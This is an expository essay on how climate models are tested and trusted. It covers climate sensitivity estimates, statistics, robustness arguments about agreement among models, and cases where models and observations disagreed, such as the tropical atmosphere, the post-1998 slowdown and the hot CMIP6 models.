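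The result was a central estimate of 3.1°C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. In 2013 the IPCC had given a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a probability of at least 66 per cent. Most of the narrowing came from ruling out low values.

Sherwood and colleagues also set out what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to lie outside the usual range, which is close to what Pielke had asked for. A value of 1.5°C or less would require clouds to dampen warming, contrary to satellite studies and fine-scale simulations. It would also require either industrial aerosols to have caused almost no cooling or the oceans to warm much more unevenly than expected. And either ancient temperatures would have to have changed less than reconstructions indicate, or sensitivity would have to vary much more between cold and warm climates than scientists think.

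A value above 4.5°C would also need several surprises, though less far-fetched ones. The historical record is weak evidence against high values because recent decades may have had an unusual pattern of warming that slowed the overall rise. The warm parts of the tropical Pacific have warmed more than the cool parts, which encourages clouds that reflect sunlight. If that pattern fades, warming could speed up. The cold of the last ice age is the strongest evidence against very high values.

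Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only if the kinds of evidence do not share an error. Kiehl's finding about compensating aerosols raises this concern, because modellers who knew the historical record may have chosen feedbacks to suit it. Sherwood and colleagues therefore based their feedback estimates on observations and process studies, and did not use the models' climate sensitivities as evidence. They still worried about one possible shared error. If the uneven Pacific warming is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the feedback evidence and the historical evidence would give estimates that are too high. Allowing for this modestly widened the 90 per cent range based on those two sources, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

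The upper end depends more on the other choices made in the analysis. Leaving out all the evidence from ancient climates raises the top of the 90 per cent range from 4.7 to 6.4°C. Assuming at the outset that every sensitivity up to 20°C is equally likely raises it to 5.7°C instead. The bottom of the range stays at 2.0°C or above in all these tests, so the case against a very low sensitivity is much firmer than the case against a high one. The result later gave scientists reason to distrust some of the models that project the fastest warming.

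New observations could still have contradicted the estimate. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used temperatures up to 2024, after two record years. They estimated a TCR of 1.81°C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.28 to 2.33°C, slightly higher than estimates from data ending in 2019. Sherwood and colleagues had estimated a TCR of roughly 1.8°C. The two figures are not fully independent, because both rely on climate models to relate one measure of warming to another.

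The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that the major conclusions of climate science generally draw on many sources in this way, not on complex models alone. In the case of climate sensitivity, someone who distrusts every full-scale climate model still has to account for the spectrum of carbon dioxide, the humidity records and the ice age. But scientists need some kind of model to work out what each observation implies about sensitivity.

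### Statistics with one planet

Climate researchers often test a claim by calculating how probable their data, or more extreme data, would be if there were no real effect. If that probability, the p-value, is below 0.05, they call the result significant. The climate scientist Theodore Shepherd thinks this method suits agricultural trials, which produce plenty of data on questions people know little about beforehand. Climate scientists often have little data, because there is one planet and the record is short, but physicists already know a great deal about how the atmosphere works.

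Shepherd also points out that a p-value answers the wrong question. It gives the probability of the data if there is no effect, whereas people want the probability that there is no effect, given the data. Getting from one to the other takes the Bayes factor and the odds one would have given beforehand:

odds after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

He cites an estimate that a p-value of 0.05 typically corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 0.4, meaning the data are 0.4 times as probable without an effect as with one. If someone initially gives "no effect" a probability of 50 per cent, the data lower it to 29 per cent. If well-tested physics had already lowered it to 5 per cent, the data lower it to 2 per cent. If there was no physical reason to expect an effect and "no effect" started at 90 per cent, it is still 78 per cent likely after a "significant" result.

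This could become an excuse to ignore awkward data, since someone who starts out certain enough will never change their mind. Shepherd answers that scientists already rely on such judgements and would do better to state them openly. Openness helps, but the starting odds also need support of their own. Laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide support the claim that the gas warms the planet, but no comparable measurements exist for many claims about regional storms or rainfall.

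### Whether parts can be tested inside a model

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, gave one of the most pessimistic accounts of what scientists can learn when a climate model succeeds or fails. They argued that complex climate models face a severe form of Duhem's problem, in which scientists may be unable to tell which part of a model is responsible for its results. They concluded that the variety of models may therefore persist instead of giving way to one best model.

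*Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) sets out several reasons that Lenhard and Winsberg gave. The parts of a model, such as its clouds and its oceans, affect one another throughout a run, so its output is not a sum of separate results. Modellers also add improvised fixes, or "kludges", that work only in combination with the rest of the code. These fixes become hard to remove because later parts depend on them. As evidence, Lenhard and Winsberg pointed to projects that had compared many models to trace errors to particular parts, and had largely failed.

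O'Loughlin replies that the comparisons may have failed for another reason. The first large one, which began in 1989, involved 31 modelling groups whose models differed in dozens of ways, and no one person knew them all. That would make errors hard to trace even if each group understood its own model perfectly. He also notes that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists tracked down some errors.

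One of his examples comes from that same project. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues found that some of 15 atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. They suspected that the simulated clouds were the cause, so they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with the observed effect. The implied heat flow was then in the right direction. If the clouds had not caused the error, the substitution would probably not have fixed it.

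Scientists can also experiment on a single model. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, modellers ran their climate model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data had made its simulations too warm, and traced the problem mainly to how its clouds responded to aerosols. The repair of CESM2's ice clouds is a similar case. In *Fixing High-ECS Models*, Castillo Brache (2022) returns to holism, using the high-sensitivity models of CMIP6.

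These cases refute the claim that nobody can ever trace an error, but not a more moderate version of it. Another study from the 1989 project examined four models descended from the same code, three of which used the same formula for rising moist air. Differences in how those three treated land and radiation seemed to affect their errors more than the shared formula did. Nearing and Gupta (2017), in *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling*, reject Lenhard and Winsberg's pessimism but concede that there is no general theory for diagnosing one component of an interacting system. Climate models also have not converged, with sensitivities ranging from 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP's fifth phase and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in its sixth.

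Holism is a much weaker objection to the calculation that began this section. Physicists can test carbon dioxide's absorption and the rise in water vapour without a global model, so the evidence for those steps doesn't depend on how well a model performs. A holist could still object that the feedbacks might interact in ways that a sum misses. Sherwood and colleagues checked for this by comparing their total with satellite measurements of how the planet's radiation varies from year to year. The check is imperfect because the climate may respond differently to a brief warm spell than to a century of warming.

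### Global direction and regional detail

Mechanisms support claims about global temperature better than claims about particular places. Winds and currents move heat around the planet without adding any, so their effects mostly cancel in the global average, and the balance between incoming and outgoing energy largely determines the temperature. Averaging over the globe also removes much of the internal variability. The effects of this movement don't cancel within a single region, where a shift in the usual path of storms can make a place wetter or drier. Shepherd reports very little confidence in how atmospheric circulation will respond to warming.

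Changes in soil moisture and vegetation alter how much sunlight the land absorbs. Sherwood and colleagues judged their effect on global temperature to be negligible, but they can significantly affect a region's climate. Regional rainfall is hard to project. Over many populated regions, including most of the poorer countries of the Global South, the models in CMIP's fifth and sixth phases project changes that could be large but differ on whether rainfall will rise or fall.

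O'Loughlin describes a 2017 study of future spring and summer rainfall in the southern Great Plains of the United States. Two global models projected an increase, probably because of their shared formula for rising moist air, which was known to trigger storms too easily. Another model simulated the present jet stream over North America as too weak and in the wrong place, so it projected changes to a jet stream unlike the real one.

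## Agreement among climate models

Two models in the Great Plains study both projected more rainfall, but probably only because they shared a formula that triggered storms too easily. Climate scientists still often treat agreement among models as a reason to believe a projection. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton surveyed six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that used agreement this way. They found hardly any discussion of how independent the models were, and only one limited attempt to develop a way to measure independence.

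Philosophers call a result robust if models or methods that differ in relevant ways agree on it. *Climate models and robustness analysis* (Harris and Frigg 2022) describes the core idea as treating a hypothesis as well supported because a sufficiently diverse set of models agrees on it. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for this in 1966. Every model of a complicated system contains simplifications that its makers know to be false. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of them. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." This argument is harder to apply to climate models because many of their simplifications are not independent.

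### Shared code and shared errors

Scientists built the first working models of the global atmosphere in the mid-1950s, and by the 1960s four groups were trying to make realistic ones. Many later groups started from an existing group's code or were founded by its former students. Writing a model from scratch was so slow and expensive that few groups did it.

Some of the 23 models used in the IPCC's 2007 assessment were very closely related. Britain's Hadley Centre contributed an old and a new version of its model, and some of the same people worked on both. Two Canadian entries were the same model run at two resolutions. Two models from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton seemed to differ only in some numerical methods and in the length of the time steps used for the ocean. Pirtle and colleagues compare such cases to similar microscopes, which would unsurprisingly show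 the same thing on the same slide.

The independence of climate models is hard to measure. In 2008 Gab Abramowitz and Hoshin Gupta proposed measuring the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. But two models that both simulate the climate correctly will also have similar outputs, so researchers using this measure would treat them as dependent and discount their agreement when it deserves the most weight. Pirtle and colleagues think researchers also need to compare the causal assumptions inside the models, which takes much more work.

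Choosing the best models can make their agreement weaker evidence. One study of the South Asian monsoon started with 22 models, kept the six that best simulated twentieth-century rainfall, and found that all six projected more summer rain. A study of Arctic sea ice also kept six models, chosen for their simulation of past ice, and only one model appeared in both groups. Judging models by their fitness for a purpose favours this kind of selection. But if the six monsoon models did well because they share some feature, that feature may also explain why they agree.

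Researchers have used the errors that models share when they simulate past climate to estimate how dependent the models are on one another overall. Parker reports that the few dozen models in a CMIP ensemble may amount to only about a dozen independent ones.

### Models as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when a majority deserves to be believed. His jury theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether summers in a region will become wetter. If each voter is right with probability r, and the voters make their mistakes independently, the probability that a majority of 11 is right is the sum

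P = Σ C(11, k) rᵏ (1 − r)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k voters are right. If each of 11 models is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 37 per cent of the time, and adding models makes things worse. A majority of 101 such models would be right only about 16 per cent of the time.

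A majority of models is less reliable when the models are not independent. If 33 independent models were each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 99 per cent of the time. If the 33 were three identical copies of 11 independent models, the figure would fall to 92 per cent. Shared errors can lower it more than copying does. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the models share a flaw that gives them the wrong answer. The majority of the 11 is then right about 83 per cent of the time, and adding more models with the same flaw cannot raise the figure above 90 per cent.

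Climate scientists usually give every model in an ensemble equal weight, a practice they call "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". Parker lists several reasons for this. The models are built in similar ways, and scientists disagree about which measures of past performance matter most for a given projection. The average of many models often matches observations better than individual models do, and the wrong weights can make a projection less accurate. Equal weighting also means the IPCC doesn't have to call any country's flagship model inferior. But a centre that submits three versions of its model gets three times the weight of a centre that submits one. The IPCC kept equal weighting as the default in its sixth assessment but departed from it for a few quantities, including global temperature.

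In the same assessment, the IPCC's maps marked a projected change as robust if at least 80 per cent of the models agreed on its direction and at least 66 per cent projected a change larger than internal variability. The IPCC does not claim that these changes are likely. In its previous assessment, it warned that nobody can derive a likelihood from model agreement without considering how dependent the models are on one another and how well they represent the relevant processes.

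Parker thinks the jury theorem explains this caution, because a model's reliability depends on the question. Suppose rainfall in some region will increase by 11 per cent, and an increase counts as significant if it exceeds 10 per cent. If most models share a small bias and project about 9 per cent, their projections will be nearly right but fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The models' reliability on whether the increase is significant is then below 50 per cent, and a large majority would be misleading.

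### Parker's doubts

In 2011 Parker argued that agreement among models justifies high confidence in a projection only if one assumes that the models are reliable on the question, and their reliability is often hard to show. She was concerned with what she called interesting hypotheses, which scientists consider worth investigating and do not already think very likely or very unlikely. She didn't doubt that the world will keep warming if greenhouse gases keep rising, since the evidence for that goes well beyond agreement among complex models.

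Her reasons were that today's models all leave out some processes that may matter, that they often simplify others in the same risky way, and that when one model gets something wrong, others tend to as well. She claimed that we mostly do not know how much agreement counts in favour of a projection, not that it counts against one.

### A cause the models share

In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2014), Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement among models can support an explanation of past warming. She discusses 14 models that included greenhouse gases and produced 58 simulations of the twentieth century. The models differed in how they represented clouds and in some of their forcings, but all of them showed warming, and their average closely matched the observed rise of about 0.8°C.

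Five models with only natural forcings also agreed with one another across 19 simulations, but they all produced too little warming. Agreement therefore does not guarantee truth, and Lloyd requires the agreed result to match observations.

Lloyd also requires evidence for the models' assumptions. Suppose three models treat greenhouse gases the same way but use different formulas for clouds and for the mixing of ocean water. Some observations support each formula, but not enough to show which is best. If all three models reproduce the observed warming, the result does not depend on one particular choice of formulas. Lloyd argues that this raises our confidence in what the models share, the absorption and emission of heat by greenhouse gases, which laboratory experiments have supported since John Tyndall's in the nineteenth century.

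Lloyd's argument requires less independence among models than Condorcet's theorem requires among voters. The models are supposed to share the greenhouse physics, and any variety in their other parts adds some support. But her argument treats the models as if scientists had picked them at random from all the models with that physics. She acknowledges that scientists assemble ensembles from whatever models are available, and the shared origins that Pirtle and colleagues describe make random selection a poor approximation. Offsetting errors in sensitivity and aerosol cooling also limit the argument, so the models' success gives stronger support to the claim that greenhouse gases caused warming than to any particular estimate of how strongly the climate responds.

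Lloyd uses measles to distinguish explanation from prediction. In her example, exposure to the virus explains every case of the disease but predicts illness poorly, because only a small percentage of the people exposed fall ill. Likewise, a climate model can correctly identify the cause of past warming and still be unreliable about rainfall in 2080. Lloyd and Parker therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest.

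### Ruling out rival explanations

Following the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, Winsberg (2018) holds more generally in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* that a further line of evidence adds support when it rules out a plausible alternative explanation of the results so far. The number of models therefore matters less than which explanations each model can eliminate. If nine models use the same cloud formula, a tenth that also uses it cannot show whether the formula produced their result, but a model with a different formula might.

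Comparisons between generations of models fit this account well. In 2013 Reto Knutti and Jan Sedláček compared the third and fifth phases of CMIP (there was no fourth) and found similar patterns of change in temperature and rainfall. If the older models' coarser grids and missing processes had produced these patterns, the newer models, with finer grids and more processes, would probably have projected something different. The agreement makes that explanation less plausible, but it does not rule out an error in a process that both generations left out.

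Winsberg applies the same reasoning to equilibrium climate sensitivity, where simulations and real-world data together have narrowed the estimates. His account also explains why Parker and Lloyd can both be right. Agreement among models that represent clouds differently may rule out a single cloud formula as the cause of the simulated warming, but leave open many explanations of why the models agree on summer rainfall in one region.

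Winsberg's rule is less useful for interpreting the IPCC's maps. Parker points out that the 80 per cent rule counts how many models agree, regardless of which ones they are. To apply Winsberg's rule to a projection on the map, a reader has to find out how the agreeing models differ and which errors those differences could have exposed.

### Whether reliability is a fair default

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* (2024), Corey Dethier challenges Parker's doubts, arguing that on yes-or-no questions we should assume models do better than chance unless we have specific evidence that they don't. Missing processes and crude simplifications make a model imprecise, but its answer would be evidence for the opposite answer only if the model did worse than chance. Modellers test their models so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed if one did.

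He shows how little reliability is needed with an example in which ten models all support a hypothesis H. Each is only 1.5 times as likely to support H if it is true as if it is false, which is very weak evidence. If the models were independent, their combined evidence would favour H by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Dethier then supposes that a shared error explains their agreement five times as well as the truth of H does, and divides by five:

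P(agreement | H true) / P(agreement | H false) = 1.5¹⁰ / 5 ≈ 11.5

Someone who began undecided should now give H a probability of about 92 per cent.

Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, if anything, but dividing by five is fairly mild. It gives the ten models the same force as about six independent ones, since 1.5⁶ is 11.4. If they counted as only three independent models, the ratio would be 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the probability would still rise considerably, to 77 per cent. Ten identical copies would count as one model and raise it only to 60 per cent.

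Agreement among individually reliable models can still be misleading. Suppose ten models test a hypothesis H. If H is true, each model independently has a 70 per cent chance of supporting it. If H is false, there is a 20 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all ten support it, and otherwise all ten reject it. Each model is therefore right at least 70 per cent of the time whether or not H is true. But the chance that all ten support H is only 2.8 per cent if H is true and 20 per cent if it is false, so their unanimous support is evidence against H.

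Dethier accepts that such cases are possible but thinks that if climate models behaved this way, scientists would have noticed in tests that the models agreed most closely where they were wrong. He cites work by Knutti and colleagues that found the opposite, with the largest errors where the models disagreed most. This is good evidence for the conditions in which scientists have been able to check models, but weaker evidence for a much warmer climate, where a process that all the models omit could matter more. Dethier's default is therefore reasonable for broad questions about temperature, where well-understood physics also supports the models. Parker's caution suits regional questions better when a small shared bias could reverse the answer.

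Dethier agrees with Parker about another large class of questions, those that require choosing between overlapping ranges. If every model gives a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, and between −100 and 100°C. Agreement can support each range against the claim that the true value lies outside it, but it can't show which range to prefer. To choose, scientists need to know how the estimates are distributed and how large their errors are likely to be.

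In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin used 13 different methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. He knew enough about the experiments to judge how far off each result might be. The results agreed to within those errors, which was powerful evidence that the true value lay within a narrow range. Climate scientists don't know the likely error of each model nearly as well.

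### Agreement as evidence of reliability

In her 2024 book, Parker suggests using agreement to find out how reliable the models are. She considers many questions of one type, such as whether summer rainfall will increase or decrease at each of many points in the middle latitudes. Models that are nearly always right would nearly always agree, and so would models that are nearly always wrong. Models that are right about half the time would often split.

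The table shows an example with 11 independent models. Parker gives the starting probabilities of 48 and 1 per cent, but the reliability levels are invented.

| Reliability of each model | Probability beforehand | Chance that at least 10 of 11 agree | Probability after one such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 51% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 1% | 90% | 2% |

A single near-unanimous result almost eliminates the middle row. Further results like it could eliminate that row entirely, but the top row would remain 48 times as probable as the bottom one. If the bottom row had started at 12 per cent instead, agreement alone could never raise the top row above 80 per cent. Other evidence, such as well-tested physics or success in simulating past climate, has to make it implausible that the models are consistently wrong.

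Parker's method therefore requires part of what Dethier assumes, but it can also show scientists that the models are not very reliable. If slim majorities are common across questions of one type, the models are probably only moderately reliable on that type, and even a correct majority would do little to identify the right answer.

The method also requires that most models have similar reliability and that the ensemble is equivalent to at least half a dozen independent models. Parker does not know how often CMIP models meet these conditions. Scientists would also have to decide which questions belong to the same type. She notes that so far the models have tended to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence, such as whether most places will warm under high emissions. Even if the method is sound, it may therefore add little for now.

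### From a spread of projections to a range

Climate models project different amounts of warming. Scientists can treat these projections as a sample and derive probabilities from them, but critics object that nobody drew the models at random from all the plausible ones. The climate scientists Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti observed in 2007 that once modellers are satisfied with a model, they rarely look for other settings that would fit the observations as well but project a different future. The spread among models is therefore probably a lower bound on the uncertainty, and the range covered by the middle 90 per cent of models could easily have less than a 90 per cent chance of including the actual warming.

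This is why the IPCC by default treats the models' 5 to 95 per cent range as only "likely", as it did with the 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming quoted at the beginning. The IPCC chose the size of that adjustment by judgement, and no calculation shows that it is large enough.

Katzav and another philosopher, Gregor Betz, are more cautious. As Parker reports their view, an ensemble shows outcomes that scientists cannot rule out, but not how probable those outcomes are. The models therefore show that warming of 1.4 to 3.1°C is possible under the scenario, but not whether 4°C is also possible. This view avoids false precision, but critics reply that it understates what scientists know. They add that it gives little help to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall, who needs to know whether a metre of sea-level rise is a remote possibility or about as likely as not.

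Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, adds that the view conflicts with successful scientific practice and provides no way to correct for known biases. For example, scientists who learn that some models warm too fast can give those models less weight in a probability distribution, but they can't do this with a list of possibilities because it has no weights.

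The choice also affects whether any outcome could refute the projection. If the ensemble shows only that 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming is possible, neither 4°C nor 0.5°C would contradict it. One outcome outside a "likely" range would be weak evidence against the IPCC's method, but many would be strong evidence. If the IPCC published 30 independent "likely" ranges and only ten contained the actual outcome, a sound method would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. Real ranges are not independent, because one error can affect many of them, so a fair test would need more ranges. Katzav and Betz may be right that scientists don't know enough to assign exact probabilities, but this test is impossible if the projections are read as giving no probabilities at all.

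### Agreement and the charge of unfalsifiability

Agreement among models can't by itself answer Pielke's question about what would contradict them, because models could agree perfectly while the climate did something else. Pirtle and colleagues add that agreement is informative only if the models could have disagreed. If shared code guarantees that another model will give the same answer, running that model doesn't test the answer.

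Agreement among models makes some excuses harder to use when a projection fails. If models with different cloud formulas project a wide range of outcomes, one of them will probably turn out roughly right, and a defender can point to that one and blame the other models' errors on their cloud formulas. If they all project the same outcome and it doesn't happen, no single cloud formula can explain the failure. Agreement therefore narrows Duhem's problem but doesn't solve it, because the failure could still come from anything the models share, or from the emissions, the observations or internal variability.

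In 2007, Richard Seager and colleagues reported that 18 of 19 models projected a drier American Southwest over the coming century. If the region instead became wetter over several decades, while emissions stayed close to the scenario the models used and no unusual pattern in the Pacific explained the change, modellers would have to look for a mistake common to nearly all the models, since they could not reasonably blame the peculiarities of one. They would also have to say which other projections depended on that mistake.

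## When models and observations disagreed

Nearly all climate models simulated more warming high in the tropical atmosphere than satellites and weather balloons recorded, and many projected more surface warming between 1998 and 2013 than occurred. Climate scientists' responses to these mismatches are better evidence of whether a projection can fail than any list of hypothetical refutations.

Parker warns that scientists could easily explain such failures away. They know the past size of several forcings, or influences on the climate, only roughly, so they can often account for a surprise by picking one set of model results and assuming fairly extreme, though not impossible, values for those forcings. If the opposite had happened, different results and assumptions might have accounted for that too. Political attacks add to the temptation by pressing scientists to show that each surprise fits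 what they already believe. Parker also describes a related mistake, hasty explanation, in which scientists find a cause that could have produced the surprise and assume that it did.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to tell good repairs to a theory from bad ones. He observed that scientists protect the central claims of a research programme by revising its auxiliary assumptions. He thought this reasonable as long as the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and he called such a programme progressive. In a degenerating programme, each revision accommodates the latest failure but predicts nothing new. Scientists may need years to find out which kind of programme they have, because the predicted facts must first be observed.

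### The tropical atmosphere

Warm, moist air rises over tropical oceans and releases heat as its vapour condenses, so the air about ten kilometres up should warm more than the surface. Christy's 2008 test, which he offered Pielke as an example of falsification, found much less of this extra warming since 1979 than the models simulated.

Ben Santer and colleagues replied the same year that the test was faulty. Christy's group had asked whether the observed trend lay within two standard errors of the average of 22 models, with the standard error calculated as

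standard error = s / √(n − 1)

where s is the spread among the models and n is their number. For 22 models, two standard errors come to only 0.44s. If trends scatter in a bell curve, a real climate that behaved exactly like one of the models would fail this test about two times in three. Adding models would make it fail more often. Santer and colleagues allowed for the full spread and for the noise in the observed trend, added newer datasets, and found that most of the mismatch was no longer significant.

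Doubting the data was reasonable too, because in 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz had found a mistake in how Christy and Spencer corrected their satellite record for drifting orbits. Fixing it raised the recorded warming.

But the mismatch remained with a longer record and better statistics. May (2022), in *Comparing AR5 to AR6*, a post on a sceptic's blog, cites later tests by McKitrick and Christy that found it statistically significant, and quotes the IPCC's changing assessments. In 2013 the panel had only low confidence that most models had overestimated warming in the tropical troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. It attributed a third to a half of the excess to simulated seas that had warmed too fast. In 2021 the IPCC's *Human Influence on the Climate System* reported medium confidence that both older and newer models overestimated warming in the upper part of this layer,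 by at least 0.1°C per decade between 1979 and 2014.

Some studies had blamed the excess warming on errors in the forcings given to older models, but by then that popular explanation had failed, because newer models with updated forcings generally still warmed too much. An explanation based on sea temperatures had better support. Modellers can separate errors in the atmosphere from errors in the ocean by supplying a model with observed sea temperatures instead of letting it calculate its own. The IPCC compared 46 models run this way with 60 that calculated their own sea temperatures, and concluded that excess surface warming was partly responsible for the excess warming higher in the atmosphere. That does not explain why the simulated seas warmed too much. Internal variability may have cooled the real tropical Pacific, or the models may respond too strongly to greenhouse gases.

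Researchers have also checked the observations against one another. In models, the ratios between trends in tropical water vapour, sea temperature and air temperature stay within narrow limits because basic physics connects them. The observed ratios vary widely between datasets, and the datasets with the most warming come closest to the models' ratios. This may mean that some satellite records understate the warming. The argument is awkward for modellers because it uses the models to question the data that are supposed to test them. The water vapour measurements could also be at fault instead.

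May complains that the IPCC dismissed the problem as unimportant. The panel did publish the error with a minimum size for it, and raised its confidence that the error was real. The offsetting change in water vapour also limits the error's effect on projected global warming. But if the error arises partly because some models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide, it matters a good deal.

RealClimate now compares 24 CMIP6 models with three satellite records of the tropical atmosphere through 2025, and shows separately the models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C. In its comparison of sea surface temperatures, the models in this range closely match the observed trend, while some of the others warm too fast. Part of that agreement is to be expected, because scientists used observed warming to choose the range.

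The mismatch over warming in the upper tropical air is the modellers' weakest case by Lakatos's standard, because they explained it only after it appeared and two generations of models have repeated it. Christy was right that the models overestimated this warming, although his 2008 statistics were wrong.

### The slowdown after 1998

From about 1998 to 2013 the surface warmed slowly, although greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising. Critics concluded that greenhouse gases were not the main cause of recent warming. Climate scientists had two main explanations. The tropical Pacific had been unusually cool, and changes in solar and volcanic activity had together warmed the planet less than modellers assumed.

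In 2013 Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie tested the Pacific explanation. They made the surface temperature in a small part of a model's Pacific follow the observed values and let the model calculate everything else. The model's global temperature then closely tracked the real one, and they concluded that Pacific variability had caused the slowdown. According to Parker, other researchers soon called this conclusion too hasty. The experiment showed that a cool Pacific could have produced the slowdown, but it did not rule out a substantial contribution from the sun and volcanoes. It also could not show why the Pacific was cool. If volcanic particles had helped to cool that patch of ocean, their effect would have been counted as internal variability.

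Other evidence on the Pacific was more informative. In 2011, during the slowdown, Gerald Meehl and colleagues searched simulations with rising greenhouse gases for periods when surface warming paused. In those periods the Pacific tended to be cool, and the ocean carried more heat than usual into its deeper layers. If the same thing was happening in the real world, the planet should have kept gaining heat, and it did. The IPCC estimates that the Earth gained energy at an average rate of 0.79 watts per square metre between 2006 and 2018, with a very likely range of 0.52 to 1.06, and that more than 90% of the heat gained since 1971 went into the ocean.

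Markus Huber and Reto Knutti estimated the size of the effect in 2014. They searched simulations without forcing for 15-year stretches in which the Pacific behaved as it had during the slowdown. Global temperature in those stretches changed by −0.06 ± 0.12°C per decade, so the cooling was plausible but the estimate was imprecise. Another group found less warming in the model runs whose Pacific happened to follow the real one.

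Chris Folland and colleagues took a different approach in 2018, using statistics instead of a climate model. They fitted monthly global temperature from 1891 to 2015 with equations such as

T = −0.06 + 0.28G + 0.06E + 0.05S + 0.04V + smaller terms

where G stands for greenhouse gases and aerosols, E for El Niño, S for the sun and V for volcanoes, each on a standardised scale. The smaller terms cover variations in the Atlantic and the Arctic. To test the method, they left out the slowdown years, refitted the equation and used it to predict the missing temperatures. They did the same for two earlier slowdowns, in 1896–1910 and 1941–1975, and the predictions were generally good. This is a fairly severe test, because an equation that gave greenhouse gases too much weight would probably have predicted too much warming in the missing years. It is not a forecast, however, since the researchers supplied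 the observed state of the Pacific.

When scientists also replaced the assumed forcings with estimates of the real ones, most of the gap between models and observations disappeared. Parker's worry applies here, because few people would have looked for errors in the forcings if the models had matched the record.

The Pacific explanation could have been proved wrong, though. If a cool Pacific had held temperatures down, warming should have sped up again once the Pacific changed, whereas the gap should have kept growing if the models had simply been too sensitive. RealClimate now finds that the long-term trends in models from CMIP's fifth phase, which date from around 2011, fit observed temperatures through 2025 well. In Lakatos's terms, the revision was progressive. The Pacific may not explain all of the faster warming, however, because air pollution over East Asia was also falling. A study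 described in *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet* (Bernstein, 2025) found that the cleaner air added about 0.05°C per decade to global warming after 2010.

### Models that ran too hot

With CMIP6, climate scientists had the opposite problem, because many of them did not believe the new models. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) found that 10 of the first 29 models had an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range at the time. Some projected 2.5 to 3°C of warming in a scenario designed to keep warming well below 2°C.

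The new models treated clouds, ice and water in more detail than their predecessors. An individual improvement of this kind can change how sensitive a model is, as Hausfather and colleagues noted in a comment excerpted by Palm (2022) in *Climate simulations*. The hot models also did well on the usual tests against past climate, and scientists considered them better than the previous generation. But their projections conflicted with theory, past observations and older models. Researchers therefore tested whether the models were fit for making projections specifically, by checking how their global temperature responded to greenhouse gases.

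Tokarska and colleagues chose the period after 1980 because global cooling from aerosols changed very little after about that year, so it could no longer hide a model's excessive response to greenhouse gases. Over the whole record since 1850, excessive aerosol cooling can hide that error. Three of the new models showed this, with little warming before 1980 and too much afterwards.

The method they used is called an emergent constraint. Researchers plot each model's simulated past trend against its TCR and fit a line:

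TCR = a + b × past trend

They then put the observed trend into the equation to calculate the TCR. In the CMIP6 models, the correlation between TCR and the trend for 1981–2017 was 0.82. Seven of the ten high-sensitivity models simulated recent warming inconsistent with observations. For the TCR estimate, Tokarska and colleagues mainly used 1981–2014, because more models had runs for those years. This gave a median of 1.6°C, with a 66 per cent range of 1.2 to 2.0°C, compared with a model median of 1.95°C before the correction.

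The IPCC acted on these results in 2021. For global temperature, it stopped weighting the models equally and averaged the ranges from three studies, including the one by Tokarska and colleagues, that had given the hot models less weight or none. It then averaged the result with the range from a simple model whose settings agreed with observations. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) calculates that this removed 15 to 29 per cent of the warming that the raw CMIP6 average projected from 2015–2020 to 2100, depending on the scenario.

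Scientists can fairly be criticized for examining the hot models closely because they disliked the results, since nobody would have demanded extra tests of models that projected what everyone expected. But the regression used every model, including the cool ones, and the ice age was independent evidence against the hottest models, as it was against CESM2. The IPCC also called its new ranges "very likely", where it would previously have called a model range only "likely". That was a riskier claim, so an outcome above the range would count more heavily against it.

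Carbon Brief's guest authors, who also wrote the comment that Palm excerpts, recommended using the hot models to study unlikely but very harmful outcomes. They put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5 per cent. But they were concerned that some researchers still averaged all the models when projecting heatwaves or crop losses, and so exaggerated the likely damage. They suggested keeping only models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, which excludes about 40 per cent of them. If that range is too low, some of the best models will have been excluded.

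### More energy than the models projected

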